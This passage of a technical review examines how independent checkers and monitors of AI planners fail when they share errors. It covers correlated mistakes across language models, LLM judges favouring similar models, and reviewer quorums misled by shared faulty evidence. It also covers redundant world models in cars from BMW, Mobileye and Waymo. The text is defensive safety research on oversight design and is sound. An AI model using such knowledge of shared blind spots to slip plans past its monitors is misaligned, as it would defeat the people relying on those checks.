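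On ALFWorld, a simulated household with 134 test tasks, the system succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier system, a difference of about half a task. The system succeeded only 88% of the time before it had learned from failed attempts. Removing the final check raised the failure rate from 2% to 9%. This suggests that requiring observed facts prevented many failures, but the check also tested whether the plan's steps fit together, so the effect of requiring observations is uncertain.

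### An experiment that would isolate independence

None of these studies holds the judge's accuracy fixed while varying how much it shares with the planner's own model, and there may be no published study that does. The experiment could use a simulated version of the warehouse in which a few floors are wet:

1. Train the planner's own model on a set of recordings.
2. Train several checking models of the same size. One uses the same recordings and encoder with a new random start. The others change only the recordings, only the encoder, or both.
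3. Collect plans that the planner considers, including those that its own model rejects, and run them all in the simulator to find out which are dangerous.
4. Adjust the checking models until they all miss the same share of the dangerous plans and reject the same share of the safe ones.
5. Count the dangerous plans that both the planner's own model and each checking model approve.
6. Repeat the experiment with new training runs, because a single pair of models may be unusually similar or different.

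Suppose that every checking model misses 10% of all dangerous plans, and that the planner's own model misses 1,000 of them. If the checker with the same recordings also misses 400 of those 1,000, and the checker with new recordings misses 150, then sharing recordings accounts for the 250 additional dangerous plans that go uncaught. Both checkers have the same overall miss rate and are the same size, so neither accuracy nor computation can explain the difference.

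The fourth step has to use plans instead of recordings, because Pandya's models were almost equally accurate on recorded actions but differed greatly in how well they ranked plans. It may also require making a good checker worse on purpose, for example by training it for less time. A developer who only wants the best checker can skip this step and choose the one that misses the fewest dangers, whatever the reason. The matched comparison instead shows which kinds of difference between models are worth the effort.

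Computing time should not prevent researchers from measuring how often two models overrate the same plan. Pandya's main study took about 21 hours on a graphics processor and produced nearly half a million combinations of situation and plan with known outcomes. Pandya compared each model's scores with the simulator's results, but researchers could use the same data to compare the two models' errors.

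The Wall task, in which faulty position labels led a planner to produce adversarial plans, would also suit such an experiment because the common cause is already known. Tian and colleagues used the model trained on corrected labels to make plans rather than check them, and the correction also changed the model's accuracy. A better test would use the faulty model for planning and compare two judges with the same overall miss rate, one trained on the faulty labels and the other on the corrected ones.

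## Measurements of shared errors among separately built AI models

Researchers have counted shared errors among hundreds of language models and a smaller number of image networks. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and the most capable models often share the most. The apparent size of the overlap depends a good deal on the measure. Researchers may not yet have counted how often two separately built world models approve the same dangerous plan.

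### How to measure shared error

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions that two models either both get right or both get wrong. It is misleading because accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a correction called error consistency. For two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, it compares the actual agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ that independent errors would produce:

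$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. The table applies this measure to three invented pairs of models, each answering 1,000 questions.

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
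| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Questions both get right | 810 | 350 | 850 |
| Questions both get wrong | 10 | 350 | 50 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement with independent errors | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Share of one model's errors that the other repeats | 10% | 70% | 50% |

The models in pair A make independent errors, yet they agree more often than those in pair B, where each model repeats 70% of the other's errors. Pairs A and C have fairly similar raw agreement, but a checker from pair C would repeat five times as many errors as one from pair A. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation coefficient between their errors, which determines how much of what the planner's own model missed the checker will miss too.

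Correlation and error consistency both count two different wrong answers as a shared failure. Another measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the questions that both get wrong. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, corrects for accuracy, treats different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probability that each model assigns to each possible answer.

When a checking model reports only "safe" or "dangerous", the correlation between the models' errors matters most. If someone compares the predicted paths, agreement on the same wrong answer matters more.

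### Different companies, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another test, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee that their errors will differ.

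Calculations give models more ways to make different mistakes. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on 500 everyday calculations and scored them against calculators made by the company Omni, where most of the team works. The chatbots, all current in October 2025, got between 45% and 63% right. The correlation between two chatbots' patterns of right and wrong answers ranged from 0.38, for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 0.65, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Together with the published accuracies, these correlations imply that Gemini was also wrong on about 55% of the questions ChatGPT got wrong, and DeepSeek on about 77% of those Claude got wrong.

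However, the wrong answers often differed. Asked what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly, three of the five chatbots each gave a different wrong amount, all within $17 of the correct $53,892.27. The correlation counts this as a joint failure, but anyone comparing the amounts to the cent would have noticed a problem. The scoring was also very strict. About a third of all errors came from rounding or precision, and many of these would not matter in a safety check.

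When models give the same wrong answers, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Asking a question again in a slightly different way does not reliably expose shared errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found 159 questions out of 4,264 on which models shared an error that tended to persist through small changes to the question, compared with about 45 expected if errors were independent.

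An average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.46 between pairs in a group of 15 frontier models. A standard statistical model fitted to that figure predicts that all 15 would fail together on 0.11% of the questions. They did so on 3.3%, thirty times as often, and a gap between the predicted and actual rates remained when the group contained only one model from each company. A few questions that nearly every model gets wrong would produce this pattern, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

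Shared errors also affect judging, which is closer to what a checking model does. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key to grade other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues had judges decide from their own knowledge whether written answers were correct. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Across nine judges and 39 models, models more similar to the judge tended to receive higher scores, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

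### The effect of rising capability

Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. On two large collections of questions, models in the more accurate groups made more similar errors. The similarity measure, CAPA, corrects for accuracy, so the trend is not explained simply by better models agreeing on right answers.

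Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers. On their four-option test, this agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only about 2 points higher when both came from the same company. On their other test, sharing a company or a base architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy.

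*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports newer measurements of models that judge which of two answers is better. Frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models alone. On a second test, the frontier judges were barely more accurate than models with downloadable weights, yet their errors remained just as correlated. The correlation therefore can't be due only to frontier judges making few errors.

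A common way to express the cost is the effective number of independent models. If $M$ models have an average correlation of $r$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\,r}$$

The six frontier judges, with $r = 0.44$, were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above $1/r$, or about 2.3.

When a frontier judge was paired with one whose weights are public, their errors had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker model may be the better checker. Suppose a planner's model is wrong in 10% of cases. A checker with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.42 would repeat 48% of the planner's errors, while a checker that is wrong in 25% of cases, with a correlation of 0.07, would repeat 34%. But the weaker checker would also reject 24% of the planner's correct judgements, compared with 6% for the stronger one.

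*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception to this trend. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were nearly uncorrelated ($r = 0.12$), while those of the weaker models correlated at about 0.90. The study is small and measures how far responses deviate rather than whether they are correct. Still, two strong models can differ, so a developer should measure the shared errors of the particular pair they plan to use.

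The cause of the trend is uncertain. Goel and colleagues found a steeper trend among models further trained to follow instructions, perhaps because their developers used similar instruction data. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Goel and colleagues also compared transformers, the architecture of most language models, with a Mamba model, which processes text differently. The Mamba model scored about 0.06 on CAPA with instruction-following transformers from two other developers, whereas a transformer from the Mamba model's developer scored about 0.16 with the same two. The researchers suspect that architecture matters less than training data, because the Mamba model resembled its developer's transformer more than it did the other developers' models. The figures still suggest that changing the architecture reduced shared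 errors, although they come from very few models.

Faulty answer keys may account for part of the trend. If the key were wrong for 6% of questions, two flawless models would each score 94%, and all their supposed errors would be identical. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 questions from MMLU, the basis of Kim and colleagues' four-option test, to an earlier review that had flagged 6.25% of them. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), three models that answer questions about images chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of joint errors, against 26% to 27% expected by chance. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, every usable answer was the same and contradicted the key.

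Wrong reference answers don't explain all of the errors that models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities and flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

### Predicting which models will fail together

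Most of these measures need questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead estimate how differently two models produce text. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a standard method. Call the response that compresses to the shorter length $a$ and the other one $b$, and let $L$ stand for compressed length. If $ab$ is the two responses joined together, the distance between them is

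$$d = \frac{L(ab) - L(a)}{L(b)}$$

For example, if two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.6. Responses that share more structure compress better together, so the distance between them is smaller. Length and choice of characters also affect the distance, so Tieman and Markou scrambled each response, measured the distances again and removed the part that the scrambled versions predicted. What remained reflects how the models order and structure their text.

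Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models with a larger structural distance shared fewer wrong answers on all ten question sets they tried, after accounting for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), but it weakened to −0.106 when they used one of two stronger methods to compare meanings. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors when they held structural distance fixed.

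Tieman and Markou then ranked all 501,942 groups of five models by this kind of diversity. With majority voting, the 200 most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. They also gave slightly more right answers. The gain is small, perhaps because the 38 models offer little diversity. But Tieman and Markou selected the groups without an answer key, which could be valuable where known outcomes are hard to obtain, as they are for dangerous plans. They propose applying the measure to records of actions and observations next.

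### Image networks and different sensors

Automated-driving researchers had looked for independent errors years earlier. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or photographed objects. When both networks learned from the same half of the training images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and about 0.74 on photographs. When they learned from separate halves, the correlation fell to 0.58 on letters and 0.65 on photographs. Adding a layer to one network, or choosing its random starting values by another method, made almost no difference. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 image classifiers and also found that data mattered more than architecture.

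Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing each of five networks a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. At least one network was right on 97% of the digits, so all five were wrong on the other 3%. Networks of the same accuracy with independent errors would almost never all be wrong on the same digit. The different angles may not explain the whole drop in correlation from the networks that read letters, because the digit networks were also less accurate and had a different task.

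They also trained networks directly to avoid each other's mistakes. A light penalty for repeating the partner's errors lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost a percentage point. A heavy penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3 but also reduced the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

Models that use very different methods can have less correlated errors than models that differ only by an added layer. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of decision trees and simpler networks. Li and colleagues used small training sets and did not try to make the models accurate, so the weaker methods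 probably made many errors of their own. They also trained eight models to predict house prices, leaving a different input out of each. The models' errors still correlated moderately to strongly, because the models shared most of their inputs.

There seems to be no published measurement of error correlations between networks that use real cameras, lidar and radar, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies the faults of such sensors. It considers independent faults a reasonable assumption in some conditions, such as when low sun blinds a camera but radar keeps measuring distances. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the vehicle combines them. It can also fail when the system has a wrong record of where the sensors point, so that each sensor appears to work but the positions they report don't match. Two networks with different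 weaknesses could still fail together because of a fault in the system that supplies their data.

### Different models reading the same faulty evidence

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses this problem for AI agents that vote on changes to computer systems. In one example, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service reports that nobody is using the copy, but its figure is out of date and three queries are still running. Three reviewers that rely on that service could all approve the deletion, even if different companies built them. Reviewers that looked at network traffic or the database's own records would see that the copy was in use.

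He and Yu simulated four arrangements of three reviewers, with a fault in one source of evidence. The table shows the share of unsafe actions each arrangement approved.

| Reviewers and evidence | Two approvals are enough | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
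| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

He and Yu's simulation used no language models. It gave each simulated reviewer a high probability of wrongly approving whenever the evidence was faulty, so the finding that different models barely help follows from that assumption. A real model might notice that a figure is implausible, and some models might be better at this than others. He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them. The simulation also leaves out faults in the model itself, which would affect every copy of it even if each copy received separate evidence.

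He and Yu's argument does not depend on the simulated percentages. They count the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and one outdated monitor informs three of them, that number is one. Adding reviewers cannot raise this number if the action still needs only three approvals.

The same way of counting faults applies to a planner and a checker that must both approve a push. If both use one camera to judge the warehouse floor, a single bad image can mislead them. If the checker uses a force sensor instead, misleading both takes two faults, unless an earlier fault affects both sensors. The count doesn't measure how likely any of these faults is.

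*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) lists several things that reviewers may share besides evidence, including training data, prompts, search results, tools and the provider's infrastructure. It argues that developers should measure the benefit of diversity instead of assuming it. Two world models with no training data in common could likewise make the same errors if they use the same search tool or simulator.

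### From answering questions to predicting the effects of actions

The warning about shared evidence applies directly to world models, since no model can correct for a fact missing from its inputs and training. The correlations are much less likely to apply to them, because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, often written to be tempting, while a predicted path can be wrong in countless ways.

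Estimates of quantities are a closer comparison to world models' predictions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that 15 small models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.59 between single estimates from different models. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families. If world models behaved similarly, two of them might both underestimate how far the box slides, by different amounts, and both approve the push.

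Forecasting events is even closer to what a world model does, although the forecasts don't concern the effects of a planner's actions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because if three models all correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors measured against the result of the toss are identical. A similar test of world models should therefore run each plan several times and compare the predictions with the range of results.

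Robot world models may also share less training data than language models do. Tieman and Markou suspect that language models resemble each other because they use similar data and methods, and because some may have learned from others' outputs. A robot maker can record its own pushes on its own floors, producing data that no competitor's model has trained on. This advantage disappears if both builders download the same public recordings or image encoder, as the builders of several world models in earlier sections did.

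The correlations in these studies could also be too low, because nobody chose the questions by searching for one model's errors, as a planner in effect does. It is also unknown whether world models grow more alike as they improve.

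## Separate checks in automated vehicles

Some automated cars already check their plans with more than one world model. In this industry, a world model is the software that locates the car, detects the objects around it and predicts how they will move. A second world model with its own sensors can therefore also check the first model's estimate of the present state.

The need for a check comes more from the limits of the software than from broken parts. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of supervised test drives in which automated driving had to be interrupted. The analysis attributed 14% of the interruptions to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies, which are built-in limitations that become dangerous in certain circumstances. For example, software that runs as designed may still fail to recognise a half-hidden pedestrian.

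### A proposer, a checker and a fallback

Engineers usually divide the work among three components: a proposer that plans a path, a checker that decides whether the path is safe, and a fallback that takes over if it is not, typically by braking. The warehouse robot can stand still after rejecting a push, but a car that rejects a path at 90 km/h needs another one immediately.

The fallback has to be safe wherever the car may drive. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that stopping is not safe in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. They compare several designs, which differ mainly in the checker's world model.

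In the simplest design, the checker tests the path against the proposer's world model. This can catch a planning mistake, but if the model leaves out a pedestrian, the checker will miss the pedestrian too. A better design gives the checker its own world model, often a deliberately simple one, and uses emergency braking as the fallback.

Another design merges the two world models before planning, so that the planner uses only the space that both mark as free. If one model shows an obstacle that isn't there, the car plans a way around it instead of making an emergency stop. But the planner then searches with both models, so it may favour paths on which both are wrong. Hanselaar and colleagues also warn that the two models' development may become intertwined.

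A fourth design uses two separate world models in addition to the proposer's own. If any of the three shows the car violating a safe distance, the car brakes or limits its steering.

Hanselaar and colleagues' Safety Shell runs two or more channels. Each channel has its own world model and planner, and could drive the car by itself. An arbiter tests every channel's path against every channel's world model, then chooses which channel drives. It uses emergency braking only as a last resort.

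### Simulated tests with one faulty world model and with two

Hanselaar and colleagues compared these designs in ten simulated tests, mostly at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. In one test a pedestrian walked in the car's lane. In others, a vehicle merged from the next lane or approached a junction where the car was turning left. The researchers first put a fault in one channel, then the same fault in two.

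The table gives the results for missed objects. "Journeys completed" is the share of runs in which the car reached its goal in reasonable time. The last column comes from a separate test in which the second world model included a ghost, meaning a pedestrian who did not exist.

| Design | Collisions, one model misses the object | Collisions, two models miss it | Journeys completed, one model misses it | Peak braking for a ghost in the lane |
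|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, no check | 100% | 100% | 0% | Not affected |
| Separate checker with emergency stop | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8 m/s² |
| Merged world models | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 m/s² |
| Three world models, one planner | 0% | 0% | 50% | 8 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.2 m/s² |

In tests, a second world model prevented every collision when only the first was faulty, but none when both missed the same object. The results were the same when the models put an object in the wrong place. When both models wrongly predicted that a merging vehicle would stop, vehicles with two-channel designs collided in 72% of runs.

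The checks caught faulty planners much more easily. When two channels both proposed a dangerous path but had correct world models, no design with a check had a collision.

In another test, one world model missed a pedestrian and the other missed a vehicle in the next lane. Every design with a check still avoided a collision. The outcome therefore depended on whether the models missed the same object, not on how many had a fault.

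The designs with three world models did well partly because the researchers always left the third one working. A fault common to all three would presumably have made these designs fail too. The simulation also made checking easier than it often is in practice, because every world model accurately predicted the movement of every detected object for three seconds unless the researchers added a fault. Real checkers often have simpler models.

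A correct detection can still come too late. In one series of runs, the second channel detected the object only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before the expected impact. The two-channel designs avoided more collisions when detection came earlier.

Hanselaar and colleagues warn against generalising from ten scenarios to all driving. They also know of no method for measuring how different two channels are, or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap. Their tests show what happens when the channels share a fault, but not how often that would occur.

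### What to do when the models disagree

If one world model shows a pedestrian and another does not, the car has to act without a way to determine which is right. Braking whenever any model shows a pedestrian reduces misses, but it also lets a false detection in a single model stop the car. Two of the designs in the table braked at 8 m/s², an emergency braking rate, for a pedestrian who wasn't there, and a following driver may not be able to stop in time.

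The choice of rule matters a lot because most planned paths are safe. Suppose a car considers a million paths, 100 of them dangerous. Each world model misses 1% of the dangerous paths and wrongly rejects 0.1% of the safe ones. The next table gives the expected errors under different rules. The middle column assumes that 40% of each model's misses share a cause across all the models. Every column assumes that false alarms are independent.

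| The car rejects a path if | Misses, all independent | Misses, 40% shared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only model objects | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Either of two models objects | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| Any of three models objects | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 3,000 |
| At least two of three object | 0.03 | 0.41 | 3 |
| Both of two models object | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |

With two models, a designer has to choose between reducing misses and reducing false alarms, but a majority rule with three models reduces both. If 40% of the misses are shared, however, no rule can bring the number of misses below 0.4. Adding a third model under the "any" rule, which raises an alarm if any model does, then produces another 1,000 false alarms and prevents almost no further misses.

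A stricter check would compare the world models directly and stop the car whenever they differ. This could reveal an error before it makes any path dangerous. But different sensors always produce slightly different pictures, and Hanselaar and colleagues note that the car would stop for many harmless differences.

The Safety Shell instead takes every alarm into account but varies its response according to how much time is left. For each path, the arbiter calculates the last moment at which emergency braking would still avoid every danger that any of the world models predicts. While that moment is far enough away, the current channel keeps control and has a chance to correct its plan. As the moment gets closer, the arbiter considers switching to another channel, and it brakes hard only when almost no time is left.

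Each alternative channel has a "consideration time", which sets how early the arbiter may switch to it. One way to choose this time is to compare braking distances. A car that brakes at a rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops after a distance of $v^2/(2a)$, so comfortable braking at $a_i$ takes more room than braking at the emergency limit $a_L$. Dividing the extra distance by the speed gives the head start that the gentler manoeuvre needs:

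$$t_i = \frac{v\,(a_L - a_i)}{2\,a_i\,a_L}$$

At 72 km/h, with comfortable braking of 3.5 m/s² and an emergency limit of 8 m/s², this is about 1.6 seconds.

In one test, the first world model placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second placed them at the roadside, about to cross. According to the second model, the first channel's path would lead to a collision, and the vehicle could delay emergency braking for another 1.6 seconds. The second channel's consideration time was 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter waited 0.1 seconds. The first channel still had not changed its plan, so the arbiter switched to the second channel, which continued the journey safely.

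The same procedure lets the car respond gently to the ghost in the lane. The arbiter can hand control to the channel that detects the ghost, which then plans a smooth path around it. A false alarm then causes a small detour instead of an emergency stop. This works only if another path is available. Hanselaar and colleagues expect that in crowded places the models may flag a problem with every path, which could leave the car unable to move.

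### BMW's traffic-jam system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. It is a Level 3 system, so the driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes its design and the method BMW used to assess its safety.

The system's "comfort channel" normally drives the car using combined data from all the sensors. The system also calculates safety limits from each type of sensor separately. If the car breaks the limits from two or more sensor types, the system switches to a safe fallback path. A single faulty sensor therefore can't trigger the fallback, or block it if the others work.

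Werling and colleagues explain the method with a simplified version of the design and invented numbers. A vehicle has stopped partly across the car's lane. Camera, radar and lidar each have their own software to track it, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three call for one. The car must not fail to react in more than five in every 10 million such encounters. Showing this by testing the complete system would take about two million successful trials.

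Separate tests of the sensors need far fewer. Werling and colleagues estimate a sensor's miss rate from $n$ trials with $k$ misses as

$$\hat p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This estimate of a sensor's miss rate is never zero, even if the sensor has not yet missed anything. Suppose the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 vehicles in 1,000 trials. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least two miss the same vehicle is about 11 in a million. Supporting the same estimate by testing the complete system would take around 100,000 trials without a failure, about a hundred times as many as testing the sensors separately.

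By the same formula, about 2,450 trials in which no sensor missed the vehicle would be enough to meet the target of five in 10 million. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If lidar also missed 1% of the vehicles that radar missed, those two sensors alone would fail together about four times in a million encounters, eight times the permitted rate.

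Werling and colleagues give a reason to expect such an overlap, which is that radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty telling a stationary object from the background. The blocking vehicle in their example is stationary, and the vote fails if two of the three sensors miss it. Rain adds another kind of dependence because it shortens the distance at which the sensors detect a vehicle and lengthens the car's stopping distance.

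BMW's method accounts for known dependencies between sensors. Engineers measure each sensor's performance separately for each dangerous scenario, so if a sensor struggles with stationary vehicles, they test it on stationary vehicles. They then model further influences that the sensors share, such as the angle of the blocking vehicle. They keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects several sensors, because it could make them fail together.

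Werling and colleagues accept treating outright failures as independent if technical measures support that assumption. In their example, the sensors are of different kinds, and each sensor's software is trained on a separate dataset. Statistical models of dependent failures exist, but the failures are so rare that it is hard to estimate how dependent they are.

These precautions address more common-cause failures than using different sensors alone. They still depend on engineers identifying the conditions that matter, because a cause nobody has thought of will be missing from both the scenarios and the model. In the simplified design, the sensors also share the brakes, a vehicle-speed measurement and an estimate of where the lane runs. Werling and colleagues leave errors in the speed measurement and lane estimate out of the example for simplicity, although the lane estimate has its own redundancy.

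A carmaker can also avoid a common cause of failure by keeping automated driving off when that cause is present. The example system does not activate in rain, and the framework lets BMW switch off automated driving on particular stretches of road.

### Mobileye's two world models

Mobileye has built one development car that drives with cameras alone and another that drives with only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete world model. In a finished vehicle, the camera system would be the main one and the radar and lidar system would be a safety backup. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this design with the usual approach, in which several sensors contribute to a single world model.

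The company argues that this greatly reduces the data needed for validation, to tens of thousands of hours for each channel, compared with hundreds of millions for a car with a single fused world model. Mobileye's earlier blog post, *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), made the same comparison with "millions" of hours.

The larger saving fits a simple calculation. If each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But if one in every 100 failures of the camera channel coincides with a failure of the other channel, both fail together once in a million hours. Testing each channel separately would not reveal the difference, as with the vote of three subsystems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed.

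In the blog post, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, and asks how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison fits two separately written programs, but both phones lose their connection if they use the same network and it goes down.

Mobileye's channels share the same safety rules. Each world model is filtered through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which calculates safe distances from the vehicles' speeds and how hard they are assumed to accelerate and brake. Filtering the models separately can reveal that one has missed a vehicle, but not that RSS overestimates how hard a vehicle can brake, because both channels use the same assumption.

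Hanselaar and colleagues raise two more objections to such rules. The safety guarantee assumes that every road user follows the rules, which is unlikely with human drivers, and some complex situations call for a response that the rules don't allow. A second world model would not fix either problem.

### The Primary–Guardian–Fallback rule

Two channels can't settle their own disagreements, and a majority vote among three works only for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to brake. If three systems each predict a slightly different position for the lane, there may be no majority. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, propose another way to combine them:

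1. The Primary predicts where the lane is.
2. The Guardian judges whether that prediction is valid.
3. If the Guardian accepts it, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the prediction of a third system, the Fallback.

They state that if each system fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, and the failures are independent, the result is wrong with a probability on the order of $\epsilon^2$. The reason is that no single failure is enough. A wrong Primary does harm only if the Guardian accepts it or the Fallback is also wrong. If the Guardian rejects a correct Primary, this does harm only if the Fallback is wrong. At least two of the three systems must therefore fail, which gives the same limit as a majority vote of three independent systems:

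$$P(\text{wrong result}) \le 3\epsilon^2$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000, the limit is three in a million. But if the Guardian accepts 10% of the Primary's wrong predictions because the two share a blind spot, the rate rises to about 100 in a million, more than thirty times the limit. The Fallback can't help in those cases because the Guardian never triggers it. Independence between the Primary and the Guardian therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the Fallback.

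Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also describe two training methods that could introduce common causes of error. A large offline "teacher" network trains smaller "student" networks for different products. An automatic system labels the training data, using powerful sensors and records of what happened next. If the camera and radar networks learned from the same teacher or labels, they could inherit the same mistakes. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz do not say in their slides whether the two networks share a teacher or labels.

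### Whether to fuse the sensors or keep them apart

Keeping the sensors apart also leaves each channel with less information. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, favours combining them. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that the company's models had far better visibility when cameras, lidar and radar worked together.

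Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz reply that a network trained on all the sensors at once may not learn to use them all. They support this with an artificial example in which three sensors each independently give the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$. Two sensors stand for radar and lidar and are easy to interpret. The third stands for the camera, and a network has to combine three of its signals to interpret it.

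Training on each sensor separately and then taking a majority vote reduces the error to the order of $\epsilon^2$. A single network trained on all the sensors together stays at an error of about $\epsilon$ for roughly $1/\epsilon$ times as long as it takes to learn the camera alone, which is a thousand times as long when $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000. This is likely because the easy sensors soon give the right answer in almost every case, leaving few examples that teach the network to use the camera.

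The example and Waymo's observation can both be right. The example shows that fusion can waste a sensor, but not that this happens in a real car. Waymo's observation is about real cars, but it concerns visibility rather than how often two systems fail together. BMW's design uses both approaches, driving with fused sensors and checking with separate ones.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo bases most of its software on a single large AI model, the Waymo Foundation Model. One part of the model fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a "World Decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the decoder also produces signals for validating those paths.

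Waymo adapts one foundation model to three tasks. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator tests the Driver, and the Critic looks for bad driving. Waymo then uses these large models to train smaller ones. Separate networks therefore drive the car and evaluate the driving, but they all derive from the same foundation model. If that model does not represent some hazard, the Driver may not respond to it, the Simulator may omit it, and the Critic may not flag it.

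Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes another check in the car, an "independent onboard validation layer". This separate AI-based system monitors every path the Waymo Driver proposes, tests each one against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a path that risks a collision.

The layer's independence depends on where it gets its information. It can test whether a turn is too sharp for the car's speed using little more than the path itself, but testing whether the path would hit a pedestrian requires the pedestrian's position. If the layer takes that position from the Driver's list of objects, it will miss every pedestrian that the Driver has missed. The two posts do not explain which sensors, data or models the layer uses.

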